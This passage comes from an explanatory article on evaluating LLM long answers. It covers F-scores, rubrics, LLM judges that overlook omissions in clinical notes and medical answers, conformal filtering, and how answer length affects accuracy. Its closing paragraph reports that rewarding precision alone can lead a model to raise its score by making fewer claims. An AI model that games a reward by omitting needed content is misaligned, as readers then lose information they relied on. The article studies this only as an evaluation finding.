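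A contradiction lowers the score by more than the 2 points subtracted from the numerator, because it also increases the denominator. In a tier of six checks, an answer that meets five and omits one scores 5/6, or 0.83. An answer that meets five and contradicts one scores (5 − 2) ÷ (5 + 2), or 0.43, which is lower than the 0.50 for meeting three and omitting three. In an otherwise perfect tier of six, one contradiction lowers the score as much as about three and a half omissions, and this number approaches four as the tier gets longer.

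This penalty reverses the order of the Florida answers. If all eight points belonged to one tier, the short answer would score 3/8, or 0.375. The long answer covers twice as much, but it meets six checks and contradicts two, so it would score (6 − 4) ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.20. The GAMUT score therefore mixes coverage and accuracy, and the share of checks met is the better measure of coverage alone. How many omissions a contradiction should count for is a value judgement, and the right number may differ between a question about pastry and one about a court deadline.

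Even a structured rubric depends on who decides what belongs on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed GAMUT's questions and drafted its rubrics from web searches, and human annotators revised both over several rounds. A small in-house team revised the rubrics because a general pool of annotators could not improve on the drafts. The drafting instructions asked for about five or more Answer-Critical checks, which probably helps explain the average of 5.9.

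Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge, and it came first in the test. The ranking stayed the same with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, which is good evidence that Gemini did not favour its own answers when judging. But both judges used the same rubrics, which began as Gemini's own account of a complete answer, so the comparison cannot rule out that the rubrics gave Gemini an advantage.

### Expert requirements and complete records

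Professionals can write the requirements themselves, as they did for Yu and colleagues' legal test, but their time is expensive and they may disagree. In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) spread the cost by using one rubric for each of 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a lawsuit or writing a clinical note. Experts spent more than ten hours on the lawsuit rubric alone. For each rubric item, a language model extracts the relevant passage from the answer being tested and from a human reference answer. The item counts towards recall only if the passage from the tested answer contains the information in the reference passage.

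This strict standard catches answers that cover the right topics but get the details wrong. The models Ruan and colleagues tested wrote something for more than 67% of the required items, but what they wrote was often inaccurate. In the 2026 version of *ExpertLongBench*, the best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 of only 33.4 out of 100.

In a few domains, records supply every checkable fact. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 timing data to list the pit stops, tyre changes and results that an explanation of a race decision should mention. Recall can then be calculated against an exact total, which open-ended questions lack.

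### Length, relevance and knowledge

Coverage is a narrower measure than length or detail. False claims make an answer longer without adding correct information, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured detail by counting supported claims. Coverage counts only the supported claims that the answer needed. The Florida answer padded with court history has more than six times as many correct claims as the short one but the same coverage.

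Coverage is the share of the needed points that an answer includes, so an answer can be entirely relevant and still have poor coverage. Every sentence of the short Florida answer is relevant, but the answer lacks five of the eight points. Another answer could include all eight points among fifty true but useless statements and score 100% on both coverage and precision. A lawyer in a hurry might then overlook the sentence on the limitation period, with the same result as if the model had left it out. Detecting such clutter requires a separate test of relevance.

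Coverage also differs from the number of facts a model knows. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) comes closer to measuring knowledge. It tests models, without sources or tools, on questions about little-known facts that have more than one verified answer. A response counts as complete if it contains every verified answer and no wrong one, partial if it contains only some and no wrong one, and failed otherwise. Conditional completeness is the number of complete responses divided by the number that are complete or partial. A model with 30 complete, 45 partial and 25 failed responses would have a conditional completeness of 30/75, or 40%.

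A model that gives only the first of two answers may not know the second, or may know it and stop early. Stopping early is plausible, because ul Islam and colleagues found that models often got a fact right when asked for it alone but wrong when asked for five facts at once. A model with a search tool can also cover points it never learned in training, so asking directly about a missing point with search switched off helps show whether the model knew it and left it out.

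## How a single score hides the difference

Many tests give each model a single number for the quality of its long answers. In some, a grader measures precision and coverage separately and a formula combines them, so the researchers can also publish the two figures. In others, an LLM judge reads the whole answer and gives it one overall grade. Separate figures may then never have existed, and the grade may barely reflect omissions, because LLM judges detect false statements far more reliably than missing facts.

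### The F-score

The usual formula is the F-score, which combines precision (P) with coverage, under its other name of recall (R):

*Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)*

The weight β (beta) sets how much recall counts. At β = 1 the result is F1, the same harmonic mean as in F1@K. F2 favours recall and F0.5 favours precision. At β = 0 the score equals precision, and as β grows the score approaches recall.

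F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses it for that reason. In this test, a model is given a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and has to list the missing lines. A model that repeated the whole document would have a recall of 100% because it listed every missing line, but a precision of about 10% because nine in ten of the lines it listed were not missing. The ordinary average of the two would be about 55%, while F1 would be about 18%.

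The formula comes from research on search engines, where precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves. Cornelis van Rijsbergen derived it in a 1974 journal paper and again in his textbook *Information Retrieval*. He began with conditions that any sensible ranking should meet. For example, if higher recall is better at one level of precision, it should be better at every level. He also assumed diminishing returns, meaning a user might give up one point of precision for an extra point of recall but refuse to make the same trade again. He acknowledged that his conditions allow more than one measure.

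Van Rijsbergen described β as the number of times more importance a user attaches to recall than to precision. This is easy to misread, because the formula gives recall β² times the weight of precision. Recall therefore has four-fifths of the weight in F2 and nine-tenths in F3. β is the ratio of recall to precision at which an extra point of either adds the same amount to the score. His book prints this ratio upside down, but its formula gives recall divided by precision. F1 weights the two equally, but it rises more when the lower one improves. If precision is 90% and recall is 50%, a small gain in recall raises F1 about three times as much as an equal gain in precision.

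The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied the F-score to written answers. Its 2003 competition included definition questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" Assessors listed the facts worth including, which they called nuggets, and marked some as vital. The organisers based recall on the vital nuggets and weighted it heavily, setting β to 5 in 2003 and 3 in 2004.

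TREC's precision was based on an answer's length, not its accuracy. Voorhees writes in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that the organisers used length because there was no effective way to list every concept in a response. Each matched nugget earned an allowance of 100 characters, and precision fell once the answer exceeded its total allowance. An answer of 1,000 characters with four nuggets had a precision of 40%, whether the rest of it was false, irrelevant or just wordy. Readers who see only an F-score may therefore not know what its components measure or how they compare.

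### Two models with the same F1

Suppose model A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and model B has the reverse.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| F2 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| F3 (TREC 2004) | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| F5 (TREC 2003) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Model A gets nine claims in ten right but omits half of what the reader needed. Model B covers nearly everything, but half of its claims are false or unsupported. They would tie on F1, but F2 would put B far ahead, and F0.5 would put A ahead by the same margin.

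Choosing β is therefore a value judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. More data about the models can't settle it, because the answer depends on the reader. Someone who will check every claim anyway might prefer B, while someone who will forward the answer unread might prefer A. People often choose β by convention. A set of university lecture notes, *Lecture 9 Information Retrieval*, lists β = 2 as a common choice, and TREC's organisers changed their weight after a year.

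Averaging over many questions can hide more. A model might alternate between cautious answers, with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and sprawling answers, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.0. Each answer has an F1 of 0.33, but if researchers average precision and recall before applying the formula, both averages are 0.6 and so is F1. The model then looks balanced, although none of its answers are. Van Rijsbergen advised against quoting a single statistic for a set of queries and recommended showing the distribution beside any average.

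### Averages, passes and penalties

Tests that use rubrics calculate a single score in other ways. The table applies several of them to the two Florida answers. The short answer had 100% precision and met three of the eight checks. The long answer had 70% precision, met six checks and contradicted the other two.

| Way of merging | Short answer | Long answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | short |
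| F1 | 0.55 | 0.72 | long |
| F2 | 0.43 | 0.74 | long |
| Average of the rubric (share of checks met) | 0.38 | 0.75 | long |
| Pass if at least 75% of checks are met | fail | pass | long |
| Pass only if every check is met | fail | fail | neither |
| Rubric average, minus 1 check per contradiction | 0.38 | 0.50 | long |
| Rubric average, minus 2 checks per contradiction | 0.38 | 0.25 | short |

A rubric average doesn't show which checks failed or why. The long answer would still score 0.75 if it had given the right deadline but left out two minor points. A pass mark makes this worse. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can recognise incomplete medical answers. For one dataset, they counted an answer as complete if it met 75% of the criteria doctors wrote for the question. By that standard, the long Florida answer is complete,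 even though its deadline is wrong.

All-or-nothing grading avoids that problem and suits work in which any gap makes an answer unusable. However, it treats an answer that lacks one minor point the same as an empty one and doesn't distinguish omissions from false statements. The pass rate also depends on how finely the experts divided the rubric. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each check would pass an eight-point rubric 43% of the time. If a lawyer reasonably merged two of the points, the pass rate would rise to 48% with no change in the model.

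Penalties for contradictions separate the two kinds of failure and then combine them again at a fixed rate. In the general form,

*score = (checks met − λ × checks contradicted) ÷ all checks*

the penalty λ (lambda) works much like β. A contradicted check is also an unmet one, so each contradiction costs as much as 1 + λ omissions. With λ at 2, an answer with seven checks met and one contradicted scores 5/8, the same as an answer with three omissions and no errors. The long Florida answer beats the short one if λ is below 1.5 and loses if it is above. GAMUT's formula is a harsher version of the same idea. Neither formula penalises the unsupported claim about sixty-day extensions, which no check covers, although that claim does lower the F-scores.

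### The case for one number

Single scores remain popular for good reasons. Precision and recall can't rank models A and B, since each model is better on one measure, but a buyer has to choose one of them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards answers that earn a higher reward, needs one number for each answer. A single score also makes it easy to compare ten versions of a model on a chart. And a merged score can reflect what people value. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees found that scores based on even the crude length-based precision correlated with people's assessments of quality in a pilot study for the TREC definition questions.

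All these uses need a single number only at the last step. Calculating an F-score already requires precision and recall, so publishing both takes almost no extra work. Readers can't recover the two figures from a published F1, but if they have both, they can calculate an F-score with their own β.

A ranking by one number can also look more certain than it is. Voorhees reports that with 50 definition questions, two systems' scores in the 2003 competition had to differ by at least 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and relatively few pairs did. Part of the noise came from merging results into a single score. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) note that systems effectively earned credit only for vital nuggets, so the median score on many TREC questions was zero. A system that found several useful but non-vital facts scored the same as one that found nothing.

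Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. If a company's model goes from a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 to 0.7 on both, its F1 rises from 0.64 to 0.70, but the share of its claims that are false or unsupported triples from 10% to 30%. A customer who relied on the older version's accuracy would want to know that before upgrading.

A single score is hardest to avoid in training, because the reward must be one number. But developers can still evaluate the trained model separately on accuracy, completeness and relevance. In the experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a reward for precision and detail improved both, but GPT-4o picked the original model's answers over the trained model's more often than not.

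Human reviewers can record errors and omissions separately without much difficulty. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers to scholarly questions, used separate labels for incomplete and incorrect answers, and applied both where needed. All ten experts in the second phase raised some form of incompleteness without prompting. The researchers warn that subtle omissions can do as much harm as major ones, because the answer still seems informative enough.

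### What LLM judges overlook

The formulas above start from a count of claims and needed points. Asking an LLM judge for one overall grade takes less work, but the judge then has to detect omissions without a list of needed points.

Models often fail to identify what is missing from a document, even with the complete original available. Fu and colleagues tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of 71.2% at naming the deleted lines. The researchers also tested three of the models on documents with foreign lines inserted. All three scored about 99.5% at finding insertions in poems, but only 30% to 74% at finding deletions.

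Fu and colleagues suggest that models detect inserted lines better than deleted ones because attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one piece of text to another, has nothing to work on where a line is missing. When they marked each gap with a short placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. A judge of real answers can't have such markers, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing. The scores are of limited interest now, since the models date from early 2025 and a simple program could do the task perfectly, but the gap between insertions and deletions has persisted.

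*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) found the same gap in medical work. AI scribes turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and LLM judges check the notes against the transcripts. To test the judges, the researchers needed notes with known gaps, but all 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore used language models to list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and then made flawed copies with one change each.

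The resulting benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, of which 495 counted towards the main results. In 293 of those, the flawed copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, which differed in what the judge checked, whether it gave a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was run once or eight times. They measured how often each judge scored the flawed copy below the perfect note, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. They also measured how often each judge flagged a note when given only that note.

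| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Perfect notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | 0–10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
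| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The first four designs are a weak test of omissions because they were instructed only to check whether the transcript supported the note. The other four were explicitly instructed to check whether anything important was missing, but still did little better than chance. When given one note at a time, they flagged either very few notes or about a third of the perfect ones.

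Rewording the instructions barely helped. An automatic optimiser rewrote the best judge's prompt, which improved the judge's discrimination by 0.004 on notes the optimiser had not used. The only useful change was explicitly instructing a judge from the researchers' own product to report omissions. This raised its detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of perfect notes, the same share as before.

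Two of the study's checks limit how far the finding extends. The main judges, all based on one GPT model, had to answer without a reasoning step, to reflect normal budgets. With a large reasoning allowance, the plain completeness judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the omissions. A Gemini judge with the same completeness prompt flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and under 4% of perfect ones. In both checks, the judges were still much better at detecting added or altered content, so the imbalance looks general, though the near-total failure to detect omissions in single notes may not be.

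### Checking one fact at a time

The more effective remedy was to stop asking what was missing. Fox and colleagues built a system that turns the question into a series of smaller ones:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. An audit removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
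4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of perfect ones. A single long prompt, which told the judge to list the facts and check each one and gave it room to reason, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. The long prompt cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the full system, but it returned only a score, while the full system names the missing fact. Even the long prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods did especially badly when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading, although these omissions are the least serious.

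A single score loses information about omissions even when the judge has a list of the facts to check. In one experiment, researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score. Its discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63, whereas a judge with a similar list that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79. With the list, the single-score judge used only four different values for 198 notes.

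The other experiment averaged the system's verdicts on individual facts to give each note a single score. Perfect notes scored 0.953 on average and notes with an omission scored 0.929. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. With the threshold set to flag 2.1% of perfect notes, this score caught 7.6% of notes with omissions. Using the same verdicts to flag any note judged to be missing a critical fact caught 20.6%, at the same rate of false alarms.

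The system was much worse than ordinary judges at spotting added or altered content, with a discrimination of 0.66. A false statement doesn't remove any facts on the list, so it has little effect on a coverage check. Fox and colleagues conclude that a system like theirs needs a separate accuracy check. The single long prompt scored 0.98 on added or altered content.

Real notes were harder for both methods. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, they caught 52% and 85% of those with a confirmed omission, but they also flagged 22% and 44% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the review could have missed omissions. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold for real notes, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones.

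Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results. They did the study at Composo, build evaluation tools professionally, and recommend a system they designed. That system resembles the method they used to build the benchmark, which could give it an advantage. A physician reviewed ten disagreements between the system and the best ordinary judge without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the system every time, but the physician is one of the paper's authors. In their favour, Fox and colleagues released the test pairs and prompts, and a deliberately simple fact-by-fact checker with different prompts did about as well at telling the paired notes apart.

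Two university studies, AbsenceBench and one by DeLucia and colleagues, provide independent support for the finding that judges overlook omissions. DeLucia and colleagues tested three models as judges of answers to patients' questions and measured how often each rated a complete answer above an incomplete one. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is again chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

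Their results also show how F1 can mislead. Adding worked examples to the best judge's instructions raised its F1 from 0.76 to 0.83 on a dataset in which 77% of the answers were incomplete, but its ability to separate complete from incomplete answers fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62. F1 rose because the judge flagged more answers as incomplete. A judge that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 0.87.

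Agreement on an overall grade can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases they gave entirely different reasons. For one answer about weightlifting in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who relied on the judge to improve the answer would have missed the clinician's concern. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini classified the reasons as matching or different.

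DeLucia and colleagues also tried checklists, but on one dataset, where the judge had to write its own, the checklists did no better than chance. Fox and colleagues had success with lists of facts, but their system could draw its list from a transcript, whereas a judge of a medical answer has to work out what the patient needs to know. Most professional questions are closer to the medical case, so the list needs to come from somewhere other than the judge.

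Past professional work is one possible guide to what an answer should include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians would cover in their summary. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and an LLM judge checks whether an AI-written summary covers each one. The system reports any that the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions. But the model may learn clinicians' bad habits, since it treats whatever they left out as unimportant.

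Two clinicians reviewed the ten leading candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 as meaningful, compared with 83 of 250 from a system that used an LLM to decide what was important. The review measured how many candidates were correct but not how many omissions the system missed, which would have required the clinicians to read every record in full. Both clinicians agreed on only 71 of those 141, so they often disagreed about whether a missing fact mattered, even with the whole record available.

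## Why accuracy and coverage pull against each other, and when both can rise

A model that makes more claims usually covers more of the needed points but also makes more mistakes. This trade-off applies within each model, though people often mistake it for a rule about models in general. A model that has better knowledge, or is better at identifying its doubtful claims, can beat another on both precision and coverage. Asking a model for a longer or shorter answer trades precision against coverage, whereas changing the model or its training can improve both.

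### Six candidate claims

Suppose a question needs eight facts, and a model has six claims it could make, with probabilities of being right of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Every correct claim supplies one of the eight facts, and the model states its surest claims first. The expected number of correct claims is the sum of the probabilities of the claims it makes. Dividing that sum by the number of claims made gives expected precision, and dividing it by eight gives expected coverage.

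| Claims made | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

(The last column assumes that errors are independent.) If the model has made *k* claims with an expected precision of *P*, one more claim with probability *p* has these effects:

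*change in precision = (p − P) ÷ (k + 1)*

*change in coverage = p ÷ 8*

Each new claim is less certain than all the earlier ones, so *p* is below *P* and precision falls. Coverage rises, but by less each time.

The trade-off depends on the model's ability to rank its claims by how likely they are to be correct. If it picked from the six claims at random, its expected precision would be 0.77 at every length, so a shorter answer would lose coverage without becoming more accurate.

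A better model might have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 for its six claims. If it stops after five claims, it has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.60. The weaker model must stop after two claims to match that precision, which limits its coverage to 0.24. The better model still faces a trade-off, since a sixth claim would raise its coverage to 0.70 but lower its precision to 0.93.

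Comparisons of real models are consistent with this. Jafari and colleagues saw a trade-off between precision and recall only in the overlong answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model with the most claims per listed fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with ordinary models from the same companies. QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5-32B (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%). DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims per answer than DeepSeek-V3 (27.0 against 30.7), and its precision was also lower (44.7% against 55.0%).

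### When a doubtful claim is worth making

Whether the model should stop at three claims or five depends on what the reader stands to gain and lose. Let *v* be the value of a true claim to the reader and *c* the cost of a false one. A claim with probability *p* of being right has an expected benefit of *pv* and an expected cost of *(1 − p)c*. It is worth including if the benefit is larger, which simplifies to

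*p > c ÷ (v + c)*

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should make five of its six claims. If the harm is three times as large as the good, the threshold is 0.75 and the model should make four. If it is ten times as large, the threshold is 0.91 and the model should make only two.

Both *v* and *c* can vary from claim to claim. For the Florida lawyer with weak excuses, the claim that the court may extend the time anyway has a high *v* because it could save the case. It has a low *c* because the lawyer would look up the authority before relying on it. The claim may therefore be worth including even if the model is unsure of it. The remark that judges usually grant sixty days has little value, so the model needs to be more certain of it before including it. Marking a claim as uncertain also lowers *c* if the reader then checks it.

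Maximising F1 implicitly applies a different threshold. In this setting, an extra claim raises F1 whenever its probability of being true exceeds half the current F1. The sixth claim in the table is probably false, with a 0.4 probability of being true, but adding it raises F1 from 0.65 to 0.66 because 0.4 is more than half of 0.65.

### Deleting claims to meet a guarantee

Software can apply a threshold after the model has written its answer, by deleting the claims with the lowest confidence scores. Mohri and Hashimoto showed in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) how to choose the cut-off so that the shortened answer comes with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) sets out the procedure:

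1. Collect the model's answers to a set of calibration questions, split them into claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Have people check which claims are true.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. This is the score of the false claim in which the model had most confidence.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
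5. In each new answer, delete the claims that don't score above this cut-off and join up the rest.

With 19 calibration answers, a 90% guarantee uses the 18th-lowest cut-off, while a 95% guarantee uses the highest. At 95%, one confident mistake in the calibration set can therefore determine how much the software deletes from every later answer.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) states the guarantee as a probability of at most α that any false claim remains. This is much stricter than requiring a precision of 1 − α. Of the six claims in the table, the model can make four and keep its expected precision above 90%, but only two if it needs a 90% chance of making no errors.

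Filtering an answer to meet a strict accuracy target removes most of what the model wrote. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) filtered Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Kept claims that had support | Non-empty answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
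| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 91.0% | 85.2% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. At the 95% target, 79% of the answers were empty, and more than one in ten of the non-empty answers still contained an unsupported claim. Precision among the remaining claims was no better than at the 80% target.

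A newer model doesn't necessarily help. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested six combinations of models and question sets, and at a 95% target the filter left claims in only 17% to 60% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had the lowest figure and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, although the two figures came from different question sets. These studies count the claims that remain and don't check whether the deleted ones were needed, so they don't measure coverage directly.

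The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that a change in how people phrase their questions, or in the model that answers them, can break this assumption. A firm that upgrades its model would therefore need to recalibrate the filter.

According to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), how much of an answer survives filtering depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones and how many false claims the model made. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) aims to improve the scores by training a model to state its confidence in each claim as it reasons.

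Another option is to make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. A model unsure whether the Florida deadline is 90 or 120 days could say that the plaintiff has a few months. That is true and prompts the lawyer to look up the deadline, but it is no substitute for the exact date. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tested this approach with five models, and *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites it as evidence that vaguer wording can work better than deletion. Simply telling two open OpenAI models how confident to be, using thresholds of 10, 50 and 90, hardly changed their error rates or coverage.

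### Longer answers

If models tend to state their surest claims first, precision should fall as answers get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested length. They checked each claim against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

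The drop is small compared with the amount of extra material. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the long biographies' additional 400 words were accurate. By the rule above, they were worth adding unless a false claim does more than about eight and a half times as much harm as a true one does good. This assumes readers wanted the extra facts, which the study didn't test.

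Zhao and colleagues examined three possible causes. One was that early errors lead to later ones. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect disappeared after that. They also put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, into the opening sentence of a biography and let the model continue. Precision in the rest was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

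A follow-up experiment tested whether the amount of preceding text was the cause. GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early life, then 200 words on their career. Precision in the career section was 92.5% after about 100 words of early-life text and 92.3% after about 400.

The remaining explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that the model runs out of reliable facts and turns to doubtful ones. To test it, they compared biographies that spent 400 words on one topic with ones that spent 200 words on each of two topics. When the topics were early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains of up to 2.9 points.

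This supports the ordering assumed in the six-claim example, at least for GPT-4o, the only model in the study. It also suggests that a long answer to a broad question is more likely to be accurate than an equally long answer to a narrow one. But a longer answer doesn't necessarily cover more. When Santillana asked five models for more complete answers, only two covered more of the facts that mattered.

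One of the study's examples fits the explanation less well. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dated his appointment as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh to February 2010. The 200-word version gave 2009, which the researchers marked as wrong. The model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment, since it gave a different date in the shorter version.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

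A model may omit a fact or get it wrong because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases by testing 13 models without search tools on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses were right on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two were in the fact's original direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two were in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it passed all four.

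*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), an August summary for Google, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The two models failed to recall 26% to 34% without a reasoning step, and 11% to 12% with one. In models designed for reasoning, that step recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 15% of those it hadn't encoded.

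The gap between storage and recall comes partly from the definitions, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes just one task, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. The failure rates are therefore higher than a user who asked one question would see. Wikipedia is also unusually well represented in training data, so these models may have encoded a much smaller share of the facts in, say, Florida appeal decisions.

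Even so, the results suggest that precision and coverage could rise together without the model learning anything new. Better recall corrects some wrong claims and supplies some facts the model would otherwise omit. In the six-claim example, it raises the probabilities themselves. However, Calderon and colleagues tested only short questions, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that reasoning models were less precise in long answers. The two findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had also undergone training focused on mathematics and programming.

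### One account out of two

Some facts have more than one published version, and a model may give only one of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tests this with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about such facts. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The instructions required models to state every value they recalled and to mention that sources disagree, so a request for brevity can't explain why a model gave only one date.

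Kimi K3, an open model from China, did best of the 32 models tested. It answered 52.4% of the questions completely, gave only some of the verified answers to 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. Failures include wrong answers and answers with none of the verified values. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same results, so incomplete answers were about twenty times as common as failures for leading models.

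Larger models improved on both accuracy and coverage. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3.5, complete answers rose from 1.7% to 32.3% and failures fell from 81.4% to 8.5%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points but slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. One small model gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only one and stated that no reputable source disagreed.

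Models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared in more web documents. This is a correlation, and the document counts come from one public collection of web pages because companies rarely disclose their training data. But it fits the Google finding that models have more trouble recalling obscure facts.

An answer that this test counts as complete isn't always better. Two news sites reported 78 and 80 votes for a New Zealand marriage bill, and the test's creators describe the case as a corrected tally. An answer that gave only the corrected figure would still count as incomplete. But for a lawyer facing two conflicting appeal decisions, leaving one out could be a serious omission.

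### Training for precision alone

Rewarding precise answers can train a model to be more accurate, but a model can also become more precise by making fewer claims. In one experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each training question and then trained it on the most precise one. Average precision rose by 10.9 points, while supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

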